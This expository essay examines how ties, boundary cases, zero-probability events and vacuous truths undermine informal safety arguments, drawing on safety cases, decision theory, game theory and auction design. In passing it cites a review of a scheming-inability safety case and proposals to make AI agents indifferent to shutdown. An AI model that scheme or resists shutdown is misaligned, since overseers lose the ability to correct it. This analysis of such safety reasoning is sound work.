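# Edge-case failures in informal safety arguments and how to catch them

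## Ties, boundaries and measure-zero events, and why informal arguments miss them

An informal safety argument uses ordinary prose, with perhaps a few symbols, to argue that a system will not cause serious harm. These arguments usually rest on general claims, such as "the system takes the best action" or "every plan that runs has passed review." An edge case is a situation that a general claim covers but that its author did not have in mind, such as two equally good actions or a day when no plan passes review. Many edge cases do no damage, but others break the argument, and the system will actually reach some of those.

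The most developed form of safety argument is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound safety case. Evidence has to establish the claims at the bottom of the argument, and each step upwards has to be logically valid, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion. An edge case can break the second condition while the first holds, so that the evidence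 is good and the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Gaps in the reasoning occur in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists poorly defined terms, missing justifications for steps and unresolved defeaters (stated reasons to doubt some part of a safety case).

### Edge cases and the phrases that hide them

A tie occurs when two or more options score exactly the same. If they tie for the top score, there is no single best option, so anyone who writes that a system "takes the best action" has assumed that no such tie occurs. A program that sorts numbers meets a tie whenever two entries are equal. *Simulation of Simplicity* (Edelsbrunner and Mücke, 1990) describes the usual remedy, which is to treat the entry that stands earlier in the list as the smaller. That rule is enough for sorting, but exact coincidences are harder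 to handle in geometry. To find out whether a point lies inside a polygon, a program can draw a horizontal half-line from the point and count the edges it crosses; an odd count means the point is inside. If the half-line passes exactly through a corner, the programmer has to decide what counts as a crossing, and some plausible decisions give wrong answers.

In a boundary case, a quantity takes its extreme or threshold value, or approaches a limit it never reaches. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, contains an example. Lean is a proof assistant, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. One definition in the collection required a count to be at most C·n^d for every natural number n. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and at n = 0 the bound is zero for any positive d while the count is at least one, so the condition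 fails. The contributors fixed the definition by requiring n > 0.

An argument that refers to "the minimum" or "the maximum" may assume a value that doesn't exist, because quantities can approach a limit without reaching it. Suppose risk falls smoothly as monitoring increases, and a rule requires the least monitoring that keeps the risk below 1 percent. No such amount exists, because if some amount keeps the risk below 1 percent, a slightly smaller amount does too.

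A measure-zero event has zero probability or volume under a given measure, but it may still be possible. For example, a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 0.5, even though 0.5 is in the range. The phrase "given that" needs care with such events. The probability of harm given that an alarm sounds is P(harm and alarm) divided by P(alarm). If the alarm has probability zero, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Writers make this mistake when they first argue that an event will never occur and then reason about what the system would do given that it did.

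If reviewers approve no plans, "every approved plan is safe" and "every approved plan is dangerous" are both true. Each is a vacuous truth, a claim about all members of a set that is true only because the set is empty. Chip designers know this problem well because they check designs against written specifications. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip security, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody sends a request. Beer and colleagues, quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), report that typically 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem. Commercial verification tools now routinely check for vacuous passes, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) finds no equivalent for the hand-written checks that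 developers put around AI agents.

### A small example

Suppose a system scores every available plan and runs the one with the highest score. Its designers have shown that the safe plan scores at least as high as any other. They conclude that the system will run the safe plan.

The designers proved that s(safe) ≥ s(x) for every other plan x, but their conclusion that the system will run the safe plan requires s(safe) > s(x). If the safe plan scores 5 and its best rival scores 4, the conclusion holds. If both score 5, the premises are still true, but the system may run either plan.

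The designers could add a tie-breaking rule under which the safe plan wins. That makes the argument valid, but it helps only when the scores are exactly equal. If a scoring error raises the rival's score to 5.001, the rule doesn't apply and the rival runs. A more robust fix is to prove a margin, the gap by which an inequality holds. Scores of 5 and 4 leave a margin of 1, so the safe plan still runs as long as each score is off by less than 0.5. This is harder to prove because the designers must show that the safe plan is better by a definite amount.

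### Why probability zero is weak protection

Under some assumptions, exact ties almost never happen. If two plans' scores are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, they tie with probability zero, because the ties lie on a diagonal line with no area when one score is plotted against the other. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves a more general result for linear objectives over a bounded region with flat sides: if the objective is drawn from a probability density, the best point is unique with probability one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relies on a similar lemma, that almost no reward functions (rules that score what an agent does) have more than one optimal pattern of visits to states.

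These results concern a random draw, but inputs often arise in other ways. An event labelled "measure zero" may still occur for at least four reasons.

**An optimiser searches for the edge case.** Optimal points tend to sit on boundaries. In the linear problems just described, the unique best point is always a corner of the region. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) works through a toy problem for an agent with no memory and a partial view of its surroundings, in which every optimal policy also lies on the boundary of the set of policies.

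Sometimes the boundary is a point where another party is indifferent. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and picks its own best reply. The table gives example payoffs for one of the paper's games, with the leader's payoff first in each cell and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
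|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let the leader play top with probability p. The follower expects 1 from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so it prefers right when p is below 0.5. In that range the leader earns 2 + 2p, which rises with p. Above 0.5 the follower switches to left and the leader earns less than 0.5. The leader's best choice is therefore p = 0.5, where the follower is indifferent. The leader gets 3 there if the follower plays right and 0.5 if it plays left, so the maximum of 3 exists only if the follower breaks the tie by playing right.

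Bulinski and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. For fixed follower payoffs and almost all leader payoffs, the best commitment is unique and either involves no randomness or creates a tie that can hurt the leader. An optimal commitment that needs randomness therefore almost surely creates a tie, even though a randomly chosen p would do so with probability zero. The leader can avoid the tie by choosing p = 0.49 and earn 2.98, so the value is robust to a small change even though the optimal strategy is not. But at p = 0.49 the follower loses only 0.02 by playing left, and that mistake leaves the leader with 0.51.

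An optimiser can also exploit boundaries repeatedly. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a game against a player who learns by a standard gradient method. An opponent can earn about 1/2 per round by switching actions whenever the learner's strategy reaches a corner, where the learner plays a single action with certainty. The best fixed commitment would earn the opponent 1/3 per round.

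An event with probability zero under random sampling can still happen when an adversary chooses the input. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and is wrong on every rational number. A random real number is irrational with probability one, so a random test finds no errors. But every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so an adversary who can change the input even slightly can always cause an error. Tanay and Griffin doubted that real neural networks learn rules this strange, but networks may be vulnerable without them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews theorems showing that, under conditions on how the data are spread, almost every input in high dimensions is either misclassified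 or close to a misclassified one.

**A designer builds the tie in.** One family of proposals makes an AI agent exactly indifferent to being switched off. Pass marks also create ties, because they erase differences above the mark. Bulinski and colleagues applied one to the game above, making the follower equally satisfied with any payoff of at least 1. The follower's 2 in the bottom row becomes a 1, and left now satisfies the follower whatever the leader does. Right is equally good for the follower only when p = 0. There the leader gets 2 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor and 1 if not. At any p above zero, the leader gets less than 1. The leader's best possible payoff therefore drops from 3 to 2, which refutes an earlier conjecture that a pass mark never lowers it. This time no nearby strategy comes close to the optimum, since the most the leader can guarantee is 1.

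**Finite precision gives a measure-zero event positive probability.** A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and Edelsbrunner and Mücke concluded that programmers are "doomed to work with degenerate data". Franklin and de Magalhães (2022), in *Implementing Simulation of Simplicity for geometric degeneracies*, note that coincidences can occur often in real data, such as a corner of one shape lying on an edge of another.

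### Harmless gaps and gaps that change the conclusion

Mathematicians have reason to be relaxed about much of this. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) recounts how the people who formalised the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, corrected hundreds of small errors, and the theorem still stands. *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2019) describes ways in which mathematical practice stays reliable even though fully formal derivations are long and fragile. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay based on acknowledged anecdotal evidence, reports that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than false claims.

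The repair log of *Formal Conjectures* supports the same conclusion. Contributors fixed 291 faulty formal statements. Only 23 of the faults came from conventions that the source had left unstated, and one came from a mathematical error in the source. Most of the others were translation slips. Some repairs required more than changing a word. Erdős Problem 978, which asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values not divisible by certain high powers, needed several extra hypotheses to match what readers had taken it to mean. However, professional mathematicians wrote these problem statements, so we can infer little from the low count about the prose in which people argue that a system is safe.

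A gap is harmless when one added hypothesis closes it and everyone concerned would accept that hypothesis, as with n > 0 in the counting bound. It changes the conclusion when the missing hypothesis is false for the system or is as hard to establish as the conclusion. In the two-plan example, the missing hypothesis is that no other plan scores as high as the safe one, which is most of what the designers had to show. The vacuous passes in hardware verification are also serious, if Beer and colleagues are right that such passes always point to a real problem.

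Computer science has a precise version of the relaxed view. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation, is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some specially constructed inputs. Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain such cases. As *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) describes it, an adversary picks any input, random noise perturbs it slightly, and the analyst measures average performance. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, an algorithm that does well by this standard performs well on almost all inputs in every small neighbourhood. A few isolated bad inputs therefore no longer determine the result, and *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS* (2026) adds that in practice there is usually some noise to remove them. The argument depends on the noise coming last, because an adversary who could respond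 to it would steer back to the bad input.

How much an edge case matters therefore depends on whether the conclusion survives a small change in the inputs, and on who or what chooses those inputs. The classifier that fails on rational numbers is safe if its input is a real number drawn at random, but unsafe if an adversary chooses the number. The tie at 5 and 5 is worse than it looks in both cases, because small independent errors in the two scores, equally likely to go up or down, would put the rival ahead about half the time.

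## Zero-probability events and ties in decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Much of it relies on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a good outcome given a certain action. As with the alarm that never sounds, the ratio formula P(A and B) / P(B) gives 0/0 when P(B) is zero. The weaker rule P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B) doesn't determine P(A given B) either, because both sides are zero whatever its value.

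### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Suppose we pick a point at random on a sphere, with each region's probability proportional to its area, and then learn that the point lies on the Greenwich meridian, the line from pole to pole through Greenwich. The ratio formula can't tell us how likely the point is to be within 30 degrees of the equator, because a line has no area and so has probability zero. The natural remedy is to apply the formula to a thin region around the meridian and let the region shrink.

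One such region is a wedge of all points whose longitude is within a small angle of the Greenwich meridian. Like the peel on an orange segment, it is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. The share of its area between latitudes −φ and φ is sin φ, the same as for the whole sphere. Since sin 30° = 1/2, half of the wedge's area lies within 30° of the equator, so the answer is 1/2 however thin the wedge is.

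Another region is a ribbon of nearly constant width, made up of all points within a small distance of the meridian. The stretch within 30 degrees of the equator covers 60 of the meridian's 180 degrees, so the answer tends to 1/3 as the ribbon narrows.

Both regions shrink to the same line, and both calculations are correct. An instrument that measures longitude with a small error would justify using the wedge, and one that measures distance from the line would justify using the ribbon.

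Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* shows that relabelling the sphere can change the conditional probability of the same event. Given that a point is on a full circle through both poles, wedges of longitude give a probability of (2 − √3)/2, or about 0.13, that it lies within 30 degrees of a pole. If the poles are moved to where the circle crosses the equator, the same stretches of the circle are centred on the new equator, and the new wedges give a probability of 1/2.

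### Is the ratio formula a definition?

If the ratio formula defines conditional probability, the question about the meridian has no answer. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) argued that the formula is not a definition. People reasoned about "the probability of this, given that" long before Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, so the formula is an analysis of an existing idea and could be wrong. Hájek then gave cases where the answer seems clear but the formula gives none. If an infinitely fine dart lands at random between 0 and 1, and we learn that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4, the chance that it hit 1/4 is surely 1/2. Any possible event also has probability 1 given itself, even when its unconditional probability is zero.

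Hájek proved that we can't avoid the problem by giving every possibility a positive probability, if probabilities are real numbers. At most n mutually exclusive events can each have probability 1/n or more, so only countably many can have positive probability, and the dart has uncountably many landing points. Hájek concluded that conditional probability should be the basic notion. The ratio formula then constrains it wherever P(B) is positive.

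Hájek also considered the reply that we should take limits over strips that shrink to the equator. Strips that are wider in the west than in the east also shrink to the equator, and they give a probability above 1/2 of being in the western hemisphere. Someone who wants the answer 1/2 has to exclude those strips without assuming that answer. Even then, the analysis would be more complicated than the ratio formula.

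Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, replies that the "clear" answers are not clear. Let X be the point where the dart lands and Y its square root. Asking whether X is 1/4 or 3/4 is the same as asking whether Y is 1/2 or about 0.87. Equal small windows around the two values of X make them equally likely, but equal small windows around the two values of Y give the lower one a probability of about 0.37, because Y is more likely to be large. Myrvold allows that we may require the answer to respect some symmetry, but regards this as our choice rather than a requirement of the problem. For the most part, Myrvold would leave these probabilities undefined.

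Easwaran accepts part of Hájek's case. Hájek claimed that the chance of tails given tails is 1 even after the coin has landed heads. Easwaran answers that nobody has a use for probabilities conditional on something already ruled out. But an exact point on a sphere has probability zero without being ruled out, and scientists need to condition on such events, for example when they ask how a particle's energy depends on the exact direction in which it leaves a nucleus.

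The remaining dispute is whether to give up conglomerability, which requires an overall probability to lie within the range of the conditional ones, or the idea that each pair of events has a single conditional probability. Every point on the sphere lies on some meridian, so if the probability of being within 30 degrees of the equator were 1/3 on every meridian, conglomerability would require it to be 1/3 overall. It is 1/2, because half the sphere's area is within 30 degrees of the equator. Kolmogorov kept conglomerability by making conditional probability also depend on the set of alternatives from which the condition comes. The probability given a circle is then defined only when the circle is treated as one of a set, such as the lines of longitude. Theorists who want a single value for each pair of events have to give up conglomerability in some cases. Rescorla, in *Some epistemological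 ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, treats the paradox as a Frege case, in which an agent's attitude depends on how the agent represents a thing as well as on the thing itself.

I wouldn't rely much on the answers Hájek treats as obvious, but science does seem to need conditional probabilities that the ratio formula can't supply.

 

### The five-and-ten problem

Zero-probability conditions are hard to avoid in decision theory because an agent has to evaluate actions it will not take. In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, an action's score is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the probability of each state of the world given that action. If an agent knows itself well enough to be certain what it will do, every other action has probability zero and therefore an undefined score of 0/0. An agent that is certain a shutdown signal will never come has the same problem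 when it reasons about that signal.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a version that uses proofs instead of probabilities. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. Its program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes 5 it gets x, and if the agent takes 10 it gets y". It takes 5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes 10. A second program, the universe, pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent has the code of both programs.

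An agent that searches for long enough takes 5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take 10. The proof uses Löb's theorem: if a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Here, P is the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search finds the proof.
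2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false first part is true whatever follows.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, and so it proves this.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

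Every step is valid, and P is true. The design fails because it treats a logical "if" as a forecast of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. More experience won't correct the error, because the agent never takes the ten dollars and so never sees what it would get.

The result depends on details of the search. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their program favours 5 by making 10 the default. An agent that instead looks for short proofs first, and acts on whatever it learns about each action, takes 10 in this simple universe because the genuine proofs are very short. But if a programmer rewrites the universe so that it behaves identically but is harder to predict, the genuine proofs get longer and a spurious one can come first. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) makes the related point that the derivation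 requires such an agent to know a good deal about the order in which it would find proofs.

Replacing certainty with near-certainty avoids dividing by zero but may still give a bad answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would go right only if it had gone insane. The conditional probability is now well defined, but it describes the effects of a malfunction instead of those of going right.

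### Two repairs and their costs

Under the "chicken rule", before comparing actions, the agent checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action, and if so it takes that action at once. Slepnev (2011) published the rule with a short proof in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and described the basic idea as joint work with Vladimir Nesov. Suppose the system proved that taking 10 yields 0. It can also prove, from the universe's code, that taking 10 yields 10. From these it can prove that the agent does not take 10. The rule then makes the agent take 10, so the system has proved something false. A sound system, one that proves only truths, therefore never produces the spurious proof.

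Slepnev originally wrote that the system would become inconsistent. A reader pointed out that it would only become unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. The result still holds, but it requires assuming that the system proves no falsehoods, which is stronger than assuming that it never contradicts itself.

The proof also assumes that the agent has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given statement is provable. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a class of agents that have such an oracle and know their search order, something like the chicken rule is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. The agent has to look first for proofs that each action yields the best conceivable outcome. If it could prove that it won't take an action, it would also find a vacuous proof that the action yields that outcome. It would then act on such a proof, which again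 would make the system unsound.

Benson-Tilsen still calls the strategy unappealing. The agent deliberately limits its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also works poorly with probabilities. A rule of taking any action that has probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number.

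Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, also found that the method can work when an agent evaluates its own actions but fail when it evaluates another program's. For example, a program might always pick Low, even though High would yield 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The evaluator looks for a proof that some action yields 3. It can prove that the program never picks Medium, and from this it can prove "if the program picks Medium, it gets 3". If it considers Medium before High, it names Medium as the best action.

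*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that spurious proofs can return through things correlated with the action. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before choosing it. A brain scan might then prove that it will picture 5, without first proving anything about its choice. If it took 10, it would have pictured 10, which contradicts the scan, and anything follows from a contradiction. This objection seems weaker against Slepnev's agent, because the same facts also prove that the agent won't take 10, and a halting oracle would detect that. It is stronger against an agent that searches only proofs up to a fixed length, because the spurious proof may fall just inside the limit and the proof that triggers the chicken rule just outside it.

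The other repair is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability ε, so every action has positive probability and the agent sees its results. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why the agent needs this evidence. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which traders bet on them. A rich trader can bet that taking 10 would go badly, on terms that cancel the bet if the agent takes 5. The agent then takes 5, so the trader loses nothing and the false belief survives. With exploration, the agent sometimes takes 10, the trader loses money, and the agent converges to taking 10 except in a fraction of cases no larger than about ε. For the same reason, decision markets, which use bets to choose between policies, need every option to have a chance of being chosen.

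If one of the available actions is disastrous, an agent that explores at random will eventually take it, given enough decisions. The random choices also have to be unpredictable to the agent. Otherwise, the agent can treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

A deeper objection is that random and deliberate acts can have different consequences. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft may go unpredicted and unpunished, so the agent learns from exploring that stealing is profitable. But an agent with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. *Two Major Obstacles* has a similar case, in which the agent earns a little for taking 10 and much more if a predictor expects it to take 5. The predictor can't foresee random choices, so its expectation doesn't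 change when the agent explores. The agent learns that taking 10 always earns slightly more, so it settles on 10 and loses the large reward.

### Threats that nobody tests

Game theorists encountered the same problem in games where players move in turn. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the incumbent can either start a price war or accommodate the new firm. The table gives example payoffs, with the entrant's listed first.

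| | Incumbent plans to fight | Incumbent plans to accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entry, although a price war would hurt the incumbent too. If the entrant is certain to stay out, the incumbent gets 2 whether it plans to fight or accommodate, because the plans differ only if entry occurs, which has probability zero. This tie makes the empty threat to fight a best reply.

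Reinhard Selten's 1975 answer was to suppose that every move has some small chance of happening by mistake, as if the player's hand trembled. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability ε, planning to fight earns the incumbent 2 − 3ε and planning to accommodate earns 2 − ε, so accommodating is better for every positive ε. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy remains a best reply along some sequence of trembles that shrink to zero, and the threat to fight fails this test.

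The test is less decisive when the incumbent can't see how the entrant has entered. Suppose the entrant can enter prepared or unprepared, and the incumbent sees only that it has entered. Accommodating earns the incumbent 1. Fighting earns 2 against an unprepared entrant and −1 against a prepared one, so fighting is better if the probability that the entrant is unprepared exceeds 2/3. The entrant's payoffs are as before. If the entrant is certain to stay out, the probability that it is unprepared, given that it enters, is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

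David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed sequential equilibrium for such cases in 1982. Each player must have a stated belief at every point where it might have to move, including points that play never reaches, and must choose its best move given that belief. The beliefs must also be limits of those that the ratio formula gives when every move has a small positive probability. These limits depend on the relative probabilities of the trembles, just as the answer on the sphere depends on whether one uses the wedge or the ribbon. If unprepared entry is three times as likely a mistake as prepared entry, the incumbent assigns probability 3/4 to the entrant being unprepared, and it fights. If the two mistakes are equally likely, that probability is 1/2 and the incumbent accommodates. Both outcomes are sequential equilibria, and Selten's test also allows both.

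Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proposed a different treatment in 1991, in which a player has an ordered list of probability distributions. The player compares actions using the first distribution and moves to the next only to break a tie. In the original entry game, the incumbent's first distribution assigns probability 1 to the entrant staying out, so the two plans tie at 2. The second distribution covers the case where the entrant enters, where accommodating is better. To condition on an event, the player uses the first distribution in the list that gives the event positive probability.

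These lexicographic probabilities let a player treat an event as infinitely unlikely and still plan for it. They act as a tie-breaking rule and have the same weakness as the rules in the two-plan example. Suppose planning to fight brings the incumbent an extra 0.001 when the entrant stays out. Fighting then has the higher expected payoff under the first distribution, so the incumbent never consults the second. An incumbent who expects mistaken entry 1 percent of the time would still accommodate, because accommodating gains about 0.02 on average.

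### What money pumps show about ties

A money-pump argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because a trader could exploit them. The classic example is an agent with cyclic preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started with less money. The argument requires strict preferences. An agent that is indifferent between the goods may swap them forever for free, but nothing in its preferences leads it to pay, so the argument gives no reason to avoid ties as such.

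Indifference can still cause trouble when it is intransitive. Let A+ be A plus one dollar, and suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but is indifferent between B and each of them. A trader could move it from A+ to B and then to A at no charge, but the agent is free to refuse. If any bonus breaks the tie, the trader can remove that freedom by adding small bonuses, so that the agent strictly prefers every trade. The agent accepts B plus 10 cents in place of A+, then A plus 20 cents in place of that. It then pays 50 cents to get A+ back and ends up 30 cents poorer.

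An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor regards them as exactly equal. For example, someone might be unable to choose between two careers, and adding 10 cents to one salary wouldn't change that. If B is incomparable with both A+ and A in this way, the bonuses don't force any trade. The agent may still trade A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves it with something worse than it had. The argument therefore shows that the agent's preferences permit this loss, but not that they require it.

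An agent can also avoid the loss by following a rule never to accept something worse than an option it has already given up. After swapping A+ for B, it would refuse to swap B for A. Critics object that its choice between B and A then depends on the past, even though neither option has changed. Anyone who thinks only future consequences should matter will count the rule as a defect, which gives the money pump some force against incomplete preferences. If past choices may matter too, the agent can keep its incomplete preferences and avoid the loss.

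### Oracles that must randomise at a tie

In all these cases, a designer could choose how to break a tie. The designer has no such choice in some problems where agents predict one another. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies programs that can ask an oracle about other programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a number p. The oracle must answer 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. It may answer at random only if the probability equals p.

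Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 0.5, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes q equal to 1.
- If q is above 0.5, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, which makes q equal to 0.

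Both cases lead to a contradiction, so q must be exactly 0.5. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as "answer 1 when the probabilities are equal", would make q equal to 1 and bring the contradiction back, so the oracle has to randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is an oracle that meets these conditions for all programs.

They used such oracles to build agents that maximise expected utility. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, they define a program that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, where u(1) and u(0) are the actions' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability exceeds 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. If action 0 has utility 0.8 and action 1 has utility 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the better action. If the utilities are equal, the probability is exactly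 1/2 and the oracle may randomise.

That freedom produces the mixed strategies of classical game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If either player's choice were predictable, the other would exploit it. At the equilibrium, each plays heads half the time, which leaves both indifferent between their actions. An indifferent player could use any mixture, but only an even one keeps the opponent indifferent. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets its conditions on the questions they ask.

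Their result assumes all players consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that this assumption is critical and hard to justify. It also reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. That makes it at least distantly plausible that real agents could approximate one. However, every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it, so in a game with several equilibria, the shared oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach.

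## Ties and hidden assumptions in auctions, matching and prediction markets

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result, such as giving an item to whoever values it most, and looks for rules that lead self-interested people to produce it. A typical theorem is that nobody gains by lying under a given set of rules, or that the rules always allow a stable outcome. Ties are common in these settings because competition pushes bids together and public authorities sort people into broad classes.

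### Ties in two auctions

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the highest of the other bids. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidders can never do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. But if two people tie for the top bid, "the highest bidder" doesn't identify a single winner. When Lange, Caminati and colleagues prepared Vickrey's theorem for machine checking, they wrote instead that "one of the highest bidders wins" (*A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers*, 2013). The proof works however the auctioneer chooses among them, including at random.

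Suppose the item is worth 10 to Alice, and she bids 10.

- If she wins, she pays at most 10, so she earns zero or more. Any other winning bid would cost her the same, and a losing bid would earn her zero.
- If she loses, someone else has bid at least 10. She could win only by paying at least that much, so she can't earn more than zero.

If Alice ties with another bidder at 10, the winner pays 10 for an item worth 10 and gains nothing, so the loser has missed nothing. The item still goes to someone who values it most. The case of a single bidder does need a repair, because there is no "highest of the other bids". Lange and colleagues found that the standard literature largely overlooks this. The repair is either to set the price to zero in that case or to require at least two bidders.

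In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, and ties matter more. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Alice and 8 to Bob, both know this, they can bid any amount, and a coin flip settles ties. The auction then has no pure equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which neither bidder randomises.

- If the bids differ, the winner could bid slightly less and still win.
- If both bid the same amount b, and b is below 10, Alice earns (10 − b)/2 on average. By bidding a tiny amount more she wins for certain and nearly doubles her earnings.
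- If both bid the same amount and it is 10 or more, Bob loses money on average and would do better to bid zero.

If Bob bids 8, Alice wants to bid the smallest amount above 8, but no such amount exists. The rule to use the least monitoring that keeps risk below 1 percent failed in the same way.

Now suppose ties go to the bidder who values the item more. If both bid 8, Alice wins and earns 2. She would lose the item by bidding less and would pay more than she needs to by bidding more. Bob earns nothing, but he could win only by paying more than 8. These bids are therefore an equilibrium. So is any shared bid between 8 and 10, but above 8 Bob is offering more than the item is worth to him and relying on losing. A shared bid below 8 is not an equilibrium because Bob would outbid Alice.

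This equilibrium also depends on a tie in Bob's payoffs. He earns zero from every bid up to 8, so he has no reason to prefer 8 to 5. If Alice expected him to bid 5, she would bid 5 too.

The coin flip does little harm in practice. If bids must be in whole cents, it is an equilibrium for Bob to bid 8.00 and Alice 8.01. Lange and colleagues point out that even financial exchanges that allow fractions of a penny have a smallest unit. Without a smallest unit, there is still an equilibrium in which Alice bids 8 and Bob picks his bid uniformly at random between 7 and 8. They tie with probability zero, and Alice earns 2. If she bid 7.90, she would earn 2.10 with probability 0.9, or 1.89 on average. Bob earns zero whatever he bids up to 8, so he has no reason to change either. In both equilibria Alice wins and pays about 8, as she does when the rule gives her the tie.

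### Making the tie-breaking rule part of the solution

Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, turned this kind of repair into a general method. Economists had usually fixed a tie-breaking rule when they described a game and then looked for an equilibrium. Simon and Zame instead made the rule part of the solution, so that a solution consists of a tie-breaking rule and strategies, possibly random, that are best replies to one another under that rule. They proved that the games they studied always have such a solution.

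The auction in cents suggests why giving Alice the tie is reasonable. She bids one unit more than Bob, so as the smallest unit shrinks, her bid approaches 8 and in the limit equals his. Alice wins at every step, so giving her the tie preserves the outcome of the realistic auctions, while a coin flip would change it abruptly.

The method shows that some tie-breaking rule works, but an auctioneer may not be able to apply it. Giving the tie to Alice requires knowing that she values the item more, and bidders usually keep their valuations private. In 2002 Matthew Jackson, Leo Simon, Jeroen Swinkels and William Zame extended the approach to games with private information. They found that a solution may not exist if the tie-breaking rule has to ignore what the players privately know. Solutions do exist if players also report their private information and the rule can use those reports, provided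 that honest reporting is in the players' interest.

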